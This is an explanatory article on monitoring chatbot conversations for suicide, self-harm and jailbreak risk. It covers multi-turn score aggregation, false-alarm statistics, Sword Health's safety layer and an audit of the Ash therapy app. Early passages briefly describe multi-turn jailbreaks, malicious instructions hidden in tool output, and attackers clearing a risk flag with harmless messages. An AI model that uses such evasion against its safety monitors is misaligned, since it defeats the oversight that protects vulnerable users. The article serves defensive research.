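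On Yan and colleagues' main benchmark, SafeDream raised the alarm an average of 1.1 turns before the chatbot complied, with a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm slightly after the chatbot had complied, with false-positive rates of 15% to 22%. When Yan and colleagues removed SafeDream's components one at a time, they found that the early warnings came mainly from the simulation, while the cumulative sum mainly reduced false alarms.

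Corll's alternative starts with the highest score and adds a bonus for persistence:

risk = highest score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of attack categories − 1).

It also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and near-identical retries, and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 0.7. If one turn in four matches a pattern worth 0.3, the total is 0.41 and the conversation continues. If all four turns match a pattern worth 0.5, the total is 0.95 and the conversation is blocked.

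On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. But Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from known attack phrases, which a pattern list can recognise. The formula caught none of the attacks in two sets that used innocuous language, because combining scores cannot recover a signal that the individual scores lack.

### False alarms from repeated checks

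If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of safe turns and its errors are independent, the share of safe conversations with at least one false alarm in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent across turns, with p at 1% and n at 30 turns, the chance of flagging a safe conversation at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that the classifier flags every turn of a conversation or none, the chance is 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives p and n × p as the lower and upper limits for any kind of dependence. In this example, the upper limit is 30%, which applies if the classifier never flags the same safe conversation twice.

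With a real classifier, the share of safe conversations that have a false alarm within 30 turns should fall between 1% and 26%, because some safe conversations are much easier to misjudge than others. Suppose 2% of safe conversations are with crime novelists and similar users, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of turns in those conversations but only 0.2% in the rest. The average is still 1% per turn, but about 8% of safe conversations would have a false alarm within 30 turns. This would happen in almost all of the conversations with these users and about 6% of the others.

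Rescoring the whole transcript probably makes errors more correlated, since consecutive inputs are nearly the same, but there is little evidence of how much. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) found no significant drop in accuracy in longer conversations. This fits the explanation, but their test had only 163 safe conversations.

Random sampling makes errors more independent across checks, because the classifier samples a new answer each time. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to "unsafe" at every check of a safe conversation. Over 30 checks with sampling at a temperature of 1, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. At temperature zero, the classifier would answer "safe" every time, apart from rare rounding effects. A safe conversation that it consistently misjudges would still cause repeated false alarms, but an operator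 can treat them as one alert.

Operators should therefore set thresholds by conversation rather than by turn. Keeping false alarms to 1% of 30-turn conversations would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% per turn if errors were independent. When errors are correlated, that limit is stricter than necessary and would cause the system to miss risky conversations for no benefit. It is better to run the complete system on stored safe conversations and count how many trigger an alarm at any point.

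Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, turn this into a rule with a statistical guarantee. An operator who wants false alarms in at most 5% of safe conversations takes n stored ones and picks the threshold at which k of them trigger an alarm, with

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 199 safe conversations, k can be at most 9. The guarantee holds on average, provided that future conversations resemble the stored ones.

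Schirmer and colleagues tested the rule on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. After each turn, Llama Guard scored the conversation so far. The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit and raised alarms earlier than more complex statistical tests, though one of those tests caught more harmful conversations. Every method caught fewer than 80% of them, which the researchers attribute to Llama Guard's scores rather than to the rule.

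A stronger guarantee needs more data. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because a threshold with a true rate of 5% would still have a 4.8% chance of raising no alarms in 59 cases. For a 1% rate, the minimum is 299. The cases must be independent, so 30 turns from one conversation do not count as 30 cases.

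Even a threshold set on enough data can still give too many false alarms if live traffic differs from that data. Gao tested probes on AI agents that had received malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of safe cases gave them in 19% to 20% of the test cases.

### When a flag should expire

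A system that carries a risk score from one message to the next also needs a rule for lowering it over time. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, warns that a running score can build up in legitimate conversations, such as a long discussion about benefits eligibility that touches on several sensitive topics. If old flags never expire, the system would treat such users as more suspicious the longer they talked.

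Each way of combining scores determines how long a score counts. The highest score so far never expires. In the moving average above, a score's influence halves with every new message. The cumulative sum falls when scores are below the normal level, so after the alarm in the example, six messages at 0.1 would bring it back to zero. With a window of recent messages, a score stops counting as soon as its message leaves the window. Mishra and colleagues point out that such a window could miss a detail that first came up at turn 5 and returned at turn 45.

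If flags expire quickly, an attacker can easily clear one by sending harmless messages until the score falls. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but do not test, requiring a sustained period of low risk before a flag clears. For example, an operator could flag a conversation when the cumulative sum reaches 0.5, but clear the flag only after the sum has stayed below 0.1 for ten messages. The best duration is unknown.

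Counting messages is a poor way to decide whether a user in crisis is still at risk. Five messages may take two minutes, and a person who mentions a plan to die and then asks for help with homework may still be in danger. A better design might let vague signs fade over a few messages but keep an explicit statement of intent on record for days, or until a person has checked on the user. That record would be sensitive health information, so it would need strict limits on access and a fixed deletion date.

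### The cost of rereading long conversations

Rescoring the whole transcript after every exchange makes the total cost grow with the square of the length. If each exchange adds m tokens, n checks process

m × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens. For 30 exchanges of 300 tokens, that is 139,500 tokens, compared with 9,000 if the classifier reads each exchange once. The ratio is 15.5 for 30 exchanges and 50.5 for 100. Mishra and colleagues' monitors have the same problem, since the reference software recomputes them from the beginning each time. The time per turn rose from 73 milliseconds at 8 turns to 1,743 at 128.

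Limiting the input to the last ten exchanges would reduce the 139,500 tokens to 76,500. Rereading the whole conversation, but only after every fifth exchange, would reduce them to 31,500 but could delay detection by up to four exchanges. An operator could avoid most of that delay by also running the check whenever a classifier that uses little compute flags the latest message as suspicious.

If new messages are only added to the end of the input, software can cache the classifier's work on the earlier text, which can save much of the computation without dropping any of the conversation. Another option is to compress the transcript. Corll cites a method that cut the tokens a safety classifier had to process by 94.6% and still caught 93.8% of attacks. Compression is riskier for users in crisis, because a summary might leave out the dog or the savings account as irrelevant.

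## Rechecking every message against the whole conversation: Sword Health's safety layer

Each time the user writes, Sword Health's safety layer runs a classifier on the new message and the whole conversation before it. Areias and colleagues described the layer in July 2026 and tested it with two general-purpose chatbots. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, a digital health company, and the company paid the tenth a fee as a scientific adviser.

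### From a user's message to the chatbot's reply

In his last request, the man with the lease and the savings account asks the chatbot for a few warm lines for a card his sister should open next weekend. A small language model with 4 billion parameters reads the request along with everything he and the chatbot have written. It labels the request safe, self-harm or harm to others. If the label is safe, the chatbot answers as usual.

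If the label is self-harm, the request goes to GPT-5-chat, which is told to confirm or reject the flag under a written clinical policy. It should look for signs of current or future danger anywhere in the conversation. It should reject flags raised by figures of speech, academic discussions, or accounts of past events without any sign of present risk. A past suicide attempt by itself is not enough to confirm or reject a flag.

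If GPT-5-chat confirms the flag, the software adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt before the chatbot replies. For self-harm, the instructions are to acknowledge what the user disclosed, express concern openly, recommend a crisis line such as 988 if the danger is imminent, and keep talking afterwards. If the signs are ambiguous, as they are here, the chatbot should first ask for clarification. It might ask the man whether he is thinking of ending his life, and then write the card if he explains that he is moving abroad.

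The instructions stay in place over later turns while the risk continues, so the chatbot should not give a helpline number once and then return to small talk. But nothing carries over to the next conversation. The layer also alerts nobody, so it can help only by improving what the chatbot writes.

### What the small classifier learned

None of this happens unless the small classifier flags the card. Sword Health trained it by a method that Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, had described in February. Language models played patients and therapists in about 300 scenarios, and the model that played the patients, GLM-4.6, also labelled their 5,812 messages. (Sword Health later revised and enlarged this training data.)

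The labelling model was given all of a patient's messages at once, whereas the classifier gets only the conversation so far. A vague message could therefore be labelled "self-harm" because of a confession three messages later. This may train the classifier to flag risk early, but it also penalises the classifier for missing risk that only later messages reveal.

The labels record whether the newest message introduces a sign of risk, not how much risk has built up. The classifier might well label the card safe, since the man never mentions death or despair. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may miss more gradual patterns.

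Sword Health tested its classifiers on 1,134 messages that psychologists wrote while playing patients. At a threshold that caught 90% of the risky messages, the 4-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 4.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. But only about 42 of the messages were risky, so the classifier would have raised about 45 false alarms and 38 correct flags, which is a good reason to add a second stage.

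### What the reasoning check adds

Areias and colleagues measured the effect of the second stage on single messages from two public data sets. Aegis 2.0 consists of prompts people wrote for chatbots, and CRADLE Bench consists of Reddit posts about mental health.

| Data set | Sensitivity, classifier alone | Sensitivity, both stages | Specificity, classifier alone | Specificity, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
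| Aegis 2.0 | 88.8% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| CRADLE Bench | 89.0% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 94.1% |

The published rates imply that false alarms fell from about 17 to 3 on Aegis, but only from 14 to 11 on CRADLE Bench. The check therefore worked much better on Aegis's general prompts than on CRADLE Bench's posts about mental health, which are closer to what Sword Health's users would write. A drop of three false alarms is too small to show that the check helps with such posts.

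The first-stage classifier missed about 11% of the risky messages in both data sets, and GPT-5-chat wrongly rejected only another 1%. The developers tuned the classifier for sensitivity, but a sensitivity of 89% is low for a pre-screen. A lower threshold might be better even though it would mean more calls to GPT-5-chat, at least for general prompts, where GPT-5-chat removed most of the false alarms.

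### Detection in simulated conversations

For the main test, the team used narratives from CRADLE Bench to create 200 fictional patients. A language model played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat and with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. This produced 662 conversations, averaging 14 turns each.

Five psychologists labelled the patients' messages without knowing whether the safety layer was on. At least three of them read each conversation, which counted as risky if any of them flagged a message in it. There were 499 risky conversations and 163 safe ones.

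In the 400 conversations with the layer on, sensitivity was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and specificity was 0.85 (0.78 to 0.91). These rates imply that the system caught about 240 of 261 risky conversations and wrongly flagged about 21 of 139 safe ones.

All the false alarms appear to have been for harm to others, since the system never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm. Areias and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge whether a threat is specific enough to act on. Harm to others is also a broad category, covering threats and the abuse or neglect of children and dependent adults.

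Sensitivity was only 0.57 for single turns. It was much higher for whole conversations because one flag is enough to catch a conversation. If a conversation contained three risky messages and the system's errors were independent, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.43³, or 92%. Misses after the first confirmed flag matter less because the instructions persist. But someone who gives only one sign of risk may have a much lower chance of being detected.

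Accuracy did not fall significantly in longer conversations. Sensitivity to self-harm was 87% in conversations of up to 10 turns and 100% in those of 19 or more, while sensitivity to harm to others fell from 97% to 86%. Only 47 conversations had 19 or more turns, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. The team also kept only conversations that ended naturally in under 50 turns, far shorter than the months of chats in the Raine case.

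### When psychologists think risk begins

The psychologists agreed more about whether a conversation contained risk than about which turns did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.79 for conversations and 0.60 for turns. (A second measure, Gwet's AC₁, was higher for turns, at 0.88 against 0.80, probably because it gives more credit for agreeing on the many safe ones.)

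The test by Farinhas and colleagues shows why a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Their three psychologists were unanimous on 94.4% of messages, yet alpha was only 0.57. They disagreed on about 64 messages, more than the 42 that a majority considered risky. Rein and colleagues had even more trouble getting consistent labels for turns in DistressBench.

In Sword Health's test, the system first flagged risk an average of 1.90 turns after the first psychologist did, with a median of 0. At least half of its flags were therefore on time or early, and the late ones must have been nearly four turns late on average, if not more, which is a long delay in a conversation of 14 turns.

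When the psychologists disagreed about the first risky turn, they differed by an average of 1.97 turns. That average leaves out the majority of conversations, in which they chose the same turn. Including those would bring their average gap below one turn, so the system's gap of 1.90 turns was about twice as large. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the system, because its gap is measured from whichever psychologist flagged the risk first.

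The psychologists' disagreement also affects the main results. If the team had required a majority to call a conversation risky, some disputed conversations would have counted as safe. The system probably flagged many of these, so its specificity would have been lower and its sensitivity perhaps higher. Counting a conversation as risky when only one psychologist flagged it is still reasonable when a missed crisis is much worse than a false alarm.

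### Better crisis responses

The psychologists also rated how the chatbots responded to risk. The table gives the estimated share of responses in each category, from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters and between conversations.

| Response to risk | Qwen3.5-27B, layer off | Qwen3.5-27B, layer on | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 28.3% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 88.5% |
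| Too weak or incomplete | 63.9% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| Excessive | 6.5% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| None | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

This is the study's strongest result. The two versions of each conversation were identical until the first confirmed flag, so differences in what patients had said before it cannot explain the improvement. The small rises in excessive responses could be due to chance.

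Even without the layer, the chatbots almost never ignored the risk. When they failed, they usually responded weakly, for example by leaving out a safety step or returning to ordinary conversation too soon. The layer therefore seems to have helped mainly by telling the chatbot how to respond to a risk it had already noticed. This fits DistressBench's finding that chatbots often recognise a crisis but leave out part of the help.

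The gain across all risky conversations would probably be a little smaller. There were 262 conversations with the layer off, almost exactly as many as the system flagged with it on, so the team seems to have made "off" versions only where detection had worked. If the layer doesn't help in the 8% of risky conversations it misses, the average gain would be about 54 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for GPT-5-chat, instead of 59 and 26.

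A more serious problem is that the chatbot's instructions include much of what the raters were looking for, such as offering suitable resources and staying with the safety issue. Some of the same employees worked on both the safety layer and the rating scheme. The overlap in content is understandable because the layer and the scheme both draw on clinical practice, but the ratings can't show whether the responses would help a real person.

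The study also did not compare the layer with the simpler option of keeping the crisis instructions in the chatbot's prompt all the time. Areias and colleagues argue that prompting alone is not enough, citing a study in which more than a third of responses were still inappropriate. But their layer also works by prompting, and differs mainly in adding the instructions when they are needed. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how much this timing matters.

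Newer chatbots may gain less from the safety layer. Without it, GPT-5-chat already responded properly more than twice as often as Qwen, and with it, GPT-5-chat improved less than half as much. The test used the October 3, 2025 version of GPT-5-chat. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that same day to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

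The psychologists saw no clear loss of rapport with GPT-5-chat and a modest improvement with Qwen. However, nobody has independently validated the rapport scale. Replies that miss the risk also score low on it, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the chatbot was warmer.

### Positive predictive value in realistic traffic

About 65% of the conversations in the detection test were risky, which is why the positive predictive value (PPV) was 92%. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic share of 1.0%. Clinicians confirmed suicide or self-harm content in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash. The table applies Sword Health's sensitivity and specificity to this and other shares.

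| Source of the share | Risky share | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Sword Health's detection test | 65% | 92% |
| Test conversations of Farinhas and colleagues | 25.4% | 68% |
| Random sample of Ash conversations | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users | 0.15% | 0.9% |

At a share of 1%, 10,000 conversations would produce 92 correct flags and 1,485 false ones. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true share on Ash could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The PPV would then be between 2% and 12%.

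These figures are probably too pessimistic for self-harm. The Ash sample counted only suicide and self-harm, while all the false alarms in Sword Health's test seem to have been for harm to others. An operator that acted only on self-harm flags would have had no false alarms in about 140 safe conversations. That result is still compatible with a false-positive rate as high as about 2%, which would give a PPV of about 30%. Harm to others needs a separate estimate of its prevalence in real conversations.

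Specificity may also be higher in live use, as it was for CMD-1 at Cerebral. The team wrote the safe scenarios to test for false alarms, and even the safe patients came from mental health narratives. Ordinary conversations about sleep or work should be easier to classify as safe.

A low PPV is tolerable here because a false alarm usually leads only to a question or a more careful reply. But at a specificity of 0.85, about one safe conversation in seven would trigger a false alarm. Farinhas and colleagues warn that unnecessary interventions can damage rapport and make people less willing to confide.

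### How much the earlier messages contribute

The study does not show how much conversational context contributed, because the team never ran the classifier on the latest message alone. Sensitivity was higher in conversations (92%) than on single messages (88%), but the two tests used different texts and scoring. The improvement in crisis responses doesn't show it either, since the chatbots could read the whole conversation with the layer on or off.

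Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, did test the effect of context separately. They had language models sort messages from Chinese Telegram groups about suicide into six levels of risk, with and without the surrounding messages. Without context, GPT-5's F1 score fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 76.4% to 73.4%, but the open model Qwen3-32B's rose from 62.5% to 67.9%. Seven models that the researchers trained for the task all scored about 3 to 9 percentage points lower without context.

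Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that context helps modestly, although they call it essential. The benefit may be smaller in a live system, because their context included messages sent after the one being classified. But they built the data set around messages containing a word or phrase linked to suicide. Context should matter more for a request like the man's card, which contains no such phrase.

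Having the earlier messages does not ensure that a model will use them. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse to a 21-turn conversation they had written about everyday tasks, putting the signs either all in the last message or at different points in the conversation. GPT-5.5 and three other models met the standards of experienced support workers in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when the signs were spread out. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting the standards in 87% of conversations with the signs spread out.

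These models were doing ordinary tasks, so a classifier that only looks for risk might do better. Peart and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which three assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received a user's messages separately, 50.0% when they received them as a conversation, and 87.5% when they received them combined in one prompt. Combining the messages helped far more than presenting them as a conversation, so it may be worth trying in a classifier too.

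Anyone could run the missing test on Sword Health's approach, because Areias and colleagues have published their annotated conversations and Farinhas and colleagues have released their classifiers. Running a classifier on the same messages with and without the earlier turns would show how much the context helps, at least for simulated patients.

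## Screening and auditing a deployed therapy chatbot: Ash

Slingshot AI audited the safeguards in Ash, its emotional support app, on 20,000 real conversations, whereas Sword Health tested its safety layer on simulated patients. Ash has two parallel safeguards. Slingshot trained the chatbot itself to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, and a separate two-stage classifier checks what users write. The audit found 80 risky conversations that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

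### Two safeguards side by side

Slingshot built Ash by training a general-purpose language model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts related to mental health, according to Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*. Tech Brew (2025) reports that a clinical team also writes responses for the model to learn from. If the chatbot recognises a risk of suicide or self-harm, it should refer the user to a crisis service such as 988.

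To test the chatbot alone, Stamatis and colleagues ran published test prompts 100 times each without the classifier. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of Ash's answers were harmful, compared with 29% of GPT-5.2's. After the follow-up "This is for a presentation", the rates were 10% for Ash and 23% for GPT-5.2. Ash is safer partly because it avoids answering some questions. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2.

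The second safeguard reads only the user's messages, not the chatbot's replies. An embeddings-based model tuned for sensitivity first passes messages with possible signs of risk to a slower language model tuned to avoid false alarms. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. Only the classifier controls the banner, so the banner can appear while the chatbot continues an ordinary conversation about, say, a suicide attempt years ago.

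A confirmed flag also starts what Slingshot calls risk mitigation mode, which monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. Five turns is short compared with the sessions in a pilot study by Hull and colleagues, where users wrote about 26 messages per session on average. Someone who disclosed a plan early in a session could return to ordinary monitoring within minutes, unless a later message raised a new flag. Sword Health's instructions to its chatbot, by contrast, stay in place while the risk continues.

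The two safeguards work in parallel, so a user gets crisis resources if either one works. One of them consists of two stages in series. However, the safeguards do not share results. If the chatbot detects a risk that the classifier missed, the user gets a helpline number in the reply, but not the banner or the closer monitoring.

### What embeddings catch that keywords miss

An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose each list had only three numbers and the lists for crisis messages tended to point in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table shows the cosine between that direction and the invented embeddings of two messages. A higher cosine indicates that a message is closer in meaning to crisis messages.

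| Message | Embedding | Cosine | Keyword match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to go to sleep and not come back" | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.95 | None |
| "My rent is killing me" | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.31 | "killing me" |

A first stage with a threshold of 0.5 would escalate the first message and clear the second, while the keyword list would get both wrong. In practice, developers train a small classifier on labelled embeddings instead of choosing a direction by hand. Slingshot trained its classifier on text written by real users rather than invented examples, so the classifier should have learned from the indirect phrases people use.

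Embeddings are still a coarse measure of risk. "I was suicidal at 16" and "I am suicidal" are close in meaning, but only the second describes a current danger. The language model in the second stage can tell them apart.

In a harder example from Slingshot AI's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, a user mentions losing a job and a partner, then asks for the tallest building in Chicago. A keyword list would find nothing. An embedding would probably capture the losses and the building, but a classifier would flag the message only if its training data had linked such combinations to risk. In the slides, Ash asks whether the user is having thoughts of self-harm before going any further. The company chose this example for a presentation, so it shows that Ash can catch such a message but not how reliably it does.

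### Auditing 20,000 conversations

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language-model judge then checked each transcript four times for a risk of suicide or self-harm. This judge is used only for the audit, not in live conversations.

The judge received more information than the live classifier: the whole session, including the chatbot's replies, and summaries of earlier sessions as background. Its instructions, which the team refined against psychologists' ratings, list warning signs such as giving away possessions, saying goodbye, and calm certainty about ending things. A judge with these instructions might well flag the man with the lease and the savings account. But the instructions also set a fairly high threshold, usually excluding a user who wishes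 to be dead but firmly denies any intention to act and engages with the conversation.

Two clinical psychologists reviewed each session that the judge flagged but the live classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on 97% of sessions. The table shows the counts for both batches at each stage of the audit, which Stamatis and colleagues published in January 2026.

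| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | – |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Live classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
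| User had received none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

### From one vote to three

Reviewing every session with even one vote makes sense in an audit that looks for missed cases, because the audit should itself miss as few as possible. Under this rule in September, the psychologists reviewed about six sessions for each confirmed risk, and Stamatis and colleagues write that they could not sustain the volume. With the stricter rule in December, the psychologists reviewed about two sessions per confirmed case.

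The stricter rule can miss sessions that the looser one would catch, and how often this happens depends on how consistently the judge flags them. If the judge flags a session with probability p in each run, the chance of at least one vote in four is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and the chance of at least three is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

| Chance of a flag in one run | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
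| 5% | 19% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 59% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 82% |
| 95% | 100% | 99% |

The new rule removes nearly all the sessions that the judge flags by a fluke. It also removes most of the sessions that are ambiguous to the judge, and a missed case is likely to be ambiguous. All three sessions in which the user received no crisis resources came from the September batch. None were found in December, but that result is hard to interpret because the stricter rule could have kept similar sessions from reaching a psychologist.

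A team with limited time could keep the one-vote rule and review only a random share of the sessions with one or two votes. If it reviewed a fifth of them, each confirmed case would represent about five cases in the full group.

### How much the classifier missed

Within the set of sessions that the judge flagged, the live classifier caught 456 and missed 80 that psychologists confirmed. Its sensitivity in that set is therefore at most

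456 / (456 + 80) = 85%.

This sensitivity is an upper limit because the psychologists did not review the 456 sessions that both the judge and the classifier flagged, and any that were not really risky would lower it. If only half were risky, the sensitivity would be 74%. There is some reason to doubt that all of them were, because the number flagged by both fell from 300 in September to 156 in December. The judge had probably flagged many of the 300 in only one or two runs.

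A later version of the paper adds a better test, the random sample of 600 sessions in which clinicians found six risky ones. The clinicians did not know how the judge or the classifier had labeled the sessions. Their result implies about 200 risky sessions in the whole audit. The classifier missed at least 80, so it caught at most 120, or 60%. This estimate is rough because it rests on six cases. If the true rate of risky sessions were 2.2%, the top of the confidence interval, there would be about 440 of them, and the classifier would have caught at most 82%.

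The random sample does not fit well with the assumption that all 456 were risky. If they were, adding the other 80 would give 536 risky sessions, or 2.7%, and a random 600 should contain about 16. The chance of finding six or fewer would be below 1%. Either many of the 456 were not risky, or psychologists who review flagged sessions are more likely to see risk than clinicians who know nothing about the flags. If the second explanation is right, some of the 80 confirmed misses are also doubtful.

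The pilot by Hull and colleagues suggests a higher sensitivity. It followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety through 7,493 sessions. The classifiers flagged 76 sessions, clinicians confirmed all 76, and a check of 1,200 random sessions found no misses. The true miss rate could still be up to 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 in the whole pilot, so the sensitivity would be at least 80%. However, the study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts serious enough to need immediate help, and the remaining users may have been easier to classify. The clinicians also knew that the classifiers had flagged the 76 sessions.

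A sensitivity between 60% and 85% seems plausible. That is low for a system whose first stage is supposed to miss very little, and the published figures do not show which of the two stages missed the cases. Slingshot should lower the embeddings model's threshold if that model cleared them, or change the language model's instructions if the language model rejected them.

Reviewing a random 100 of the 456 sessions would have narrowed the range considerably, for less than a third of the work the psychologists put into the other 344. A precise estimate from random sampling alone would take much more work. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, clinicians would need roughly 200 risky sessions. If 1% of sessions were risky, they would have to read all 20,000 to find that many.

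### Three sessions without crisis resources

The combined performance of the two safeguards matters more to users than the performance of either one alone. Only three of the sessions that psychologists confirmed as risky contained no crisis resources, and all three concerned self-harm, not suicide. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 sessions that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions, so the system could not have failed in them. Among the remaining 536, the failure rate is 0.56%.

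| Denominator | Sessions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Sessions that the judge flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| The same, without the 264 that psychologists cleared | 536 | 0.56% |
| Risky sessions, estimated from the random sample | about 200 | 1.5% |
| Confirmed sessions that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.8% |

The fourth row comes closest to what a user at risk would want to know. All of these rates are lower limits in one respect, because they include only the failures that the judge flagged for the psychologists.

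The random sample was meant to catch failures that the judge missed, and clinicians found none in its 600 sessions. If the system failed in 0.5% of all sessions, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so Stamatis and colleagues put the rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. This bound still allows a high failure rate in risky sessions. Only about 1% of sessions are risky, so a system that failed in half of them would fail in about 0.5% of all sessions. The six risky sessions in the sample give a slightly tighter limit. With no failures in six, the true failure rate among risky sessions could still be as high as 39%.

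The three known failures varied in seriousness. In one, the user wrote "SH" at the end of the session, which could have meant self-harm. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. It recommended 988 two sessions later. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who had an urge to cut themselves, again without giving a number, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and did so again three days afterwards.

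In the January version of the paper, the team called these edge cases rather than true misses. This seems fair for the last two, since the chatbot detected the risk and responded sensibly. But the same standard should apply to the 77 successes. They count as successes because the chatbot gave a crisis service's details, and DistressBench showed that a reply can do that and still omit other steps that clinicians consider necessary.

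### The user with a private code

One user had told Ash about a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts, self-harm or scars. Colours showed the level of danger, with black for thinking about it intensely and red for being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in shapes and colours, the classifier did not flag these messages, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

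A screen that reads messages separately cannot do this, however good its embeddings are. The embedding of "it's red today" lies near other remarks about colour, because the sentence is about colour to anyone who has not read the definition of the code. A threshold low enough to catch the message would also flag every mention of the colour red. The verifier could not catch it either, because the first stage never escalated it. Even if the explanation of the code triggered a flag, the closer monitoring would have ended within five turns.

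This user's code is an extreme case of a common problem. "I did it again", "tonight, then" and a request for a few lines on a card can each be alarming or trivial depending on what came before. Slingshot could give its first stage the last several messages as well as the newest one, but that stage would still lack a definition from an earlier session. Slingshot could also treat the chatbot's own crisis response as a flag that turns on the banner and the monitoring. This would take almost no extra computation, and it would have activated the second safeguard in the 77 sessions.

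The chatbot gave crisis resources in 96% of the confirmed sessions that the classifier had missed, possibly because it had access to the whole conversation. Backup checks often fail on the same cases as the first check, but these two safeguards use different information, as do Anthropic's probe and its external classifier.

The 96% is probably too high, though, because the audit would tend to overlook sessions in which the chatbot missed the risk. The judge read the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages, and a reply that mentions 988 is a strong hint that the user may be at risk. When the chatbot missed the risk, the judge had no such hint and was more likely to miss it too. Running the judge again on the users' messages alone would show how large this effect is.

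### Who did the audit, and what happened to the users

Four of the six people who wrote the audit work for Slingshot. A fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University, declares no competing interests, but the paper's funding statement lists Slingshot's support for his research, and Hull and colleagues disclose in the pilot study that he received a research grant from the company. These ties do not make the counts wrong, and the team published figures that allow a less favorable interpretation than its own. But the team also decided what counted as risk or failure and which sessions psychologists would review, and outsiders cannot check those decisions because the transcripts are confidential.

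The audit also covers only users who agreed to share their conversations. People who fear that an app might report them may be less likely to agree and more guarded in what they write, so the failure rate among them could be higher.

Few outsiders have commented so far. In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel (2026), a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, finds the results reassuring but notes that nobody knows how many cases the judge missed. He is more sceptical about the crisis response. He knows of only one study of whether people follow up on a helpline referral from an app. In that study, about a third of users said they would, but the study did not verify how many called.

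Researchers cannot settle that from transcripts. Morrin (2026) argues that similar words can reflect very different states of mind, and that safety research should, with users' consent, link their conversations to what happens to them afterwards. For Ash, a first step would be to ask users, a day after the banner appears, whether they have contacted anyone.

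## Classifier alerts reviewed by clinicians: the Sona study

When Ash detects a risk of suicide, it shows the user a banner, but with Sona, another mental health chatbot, a clinician phones the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tried Sona's approach with 1,274 American adults. Glasner is chief scientific officer of Pelago, which makes Sona.

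### From a questionnaire to a classifier

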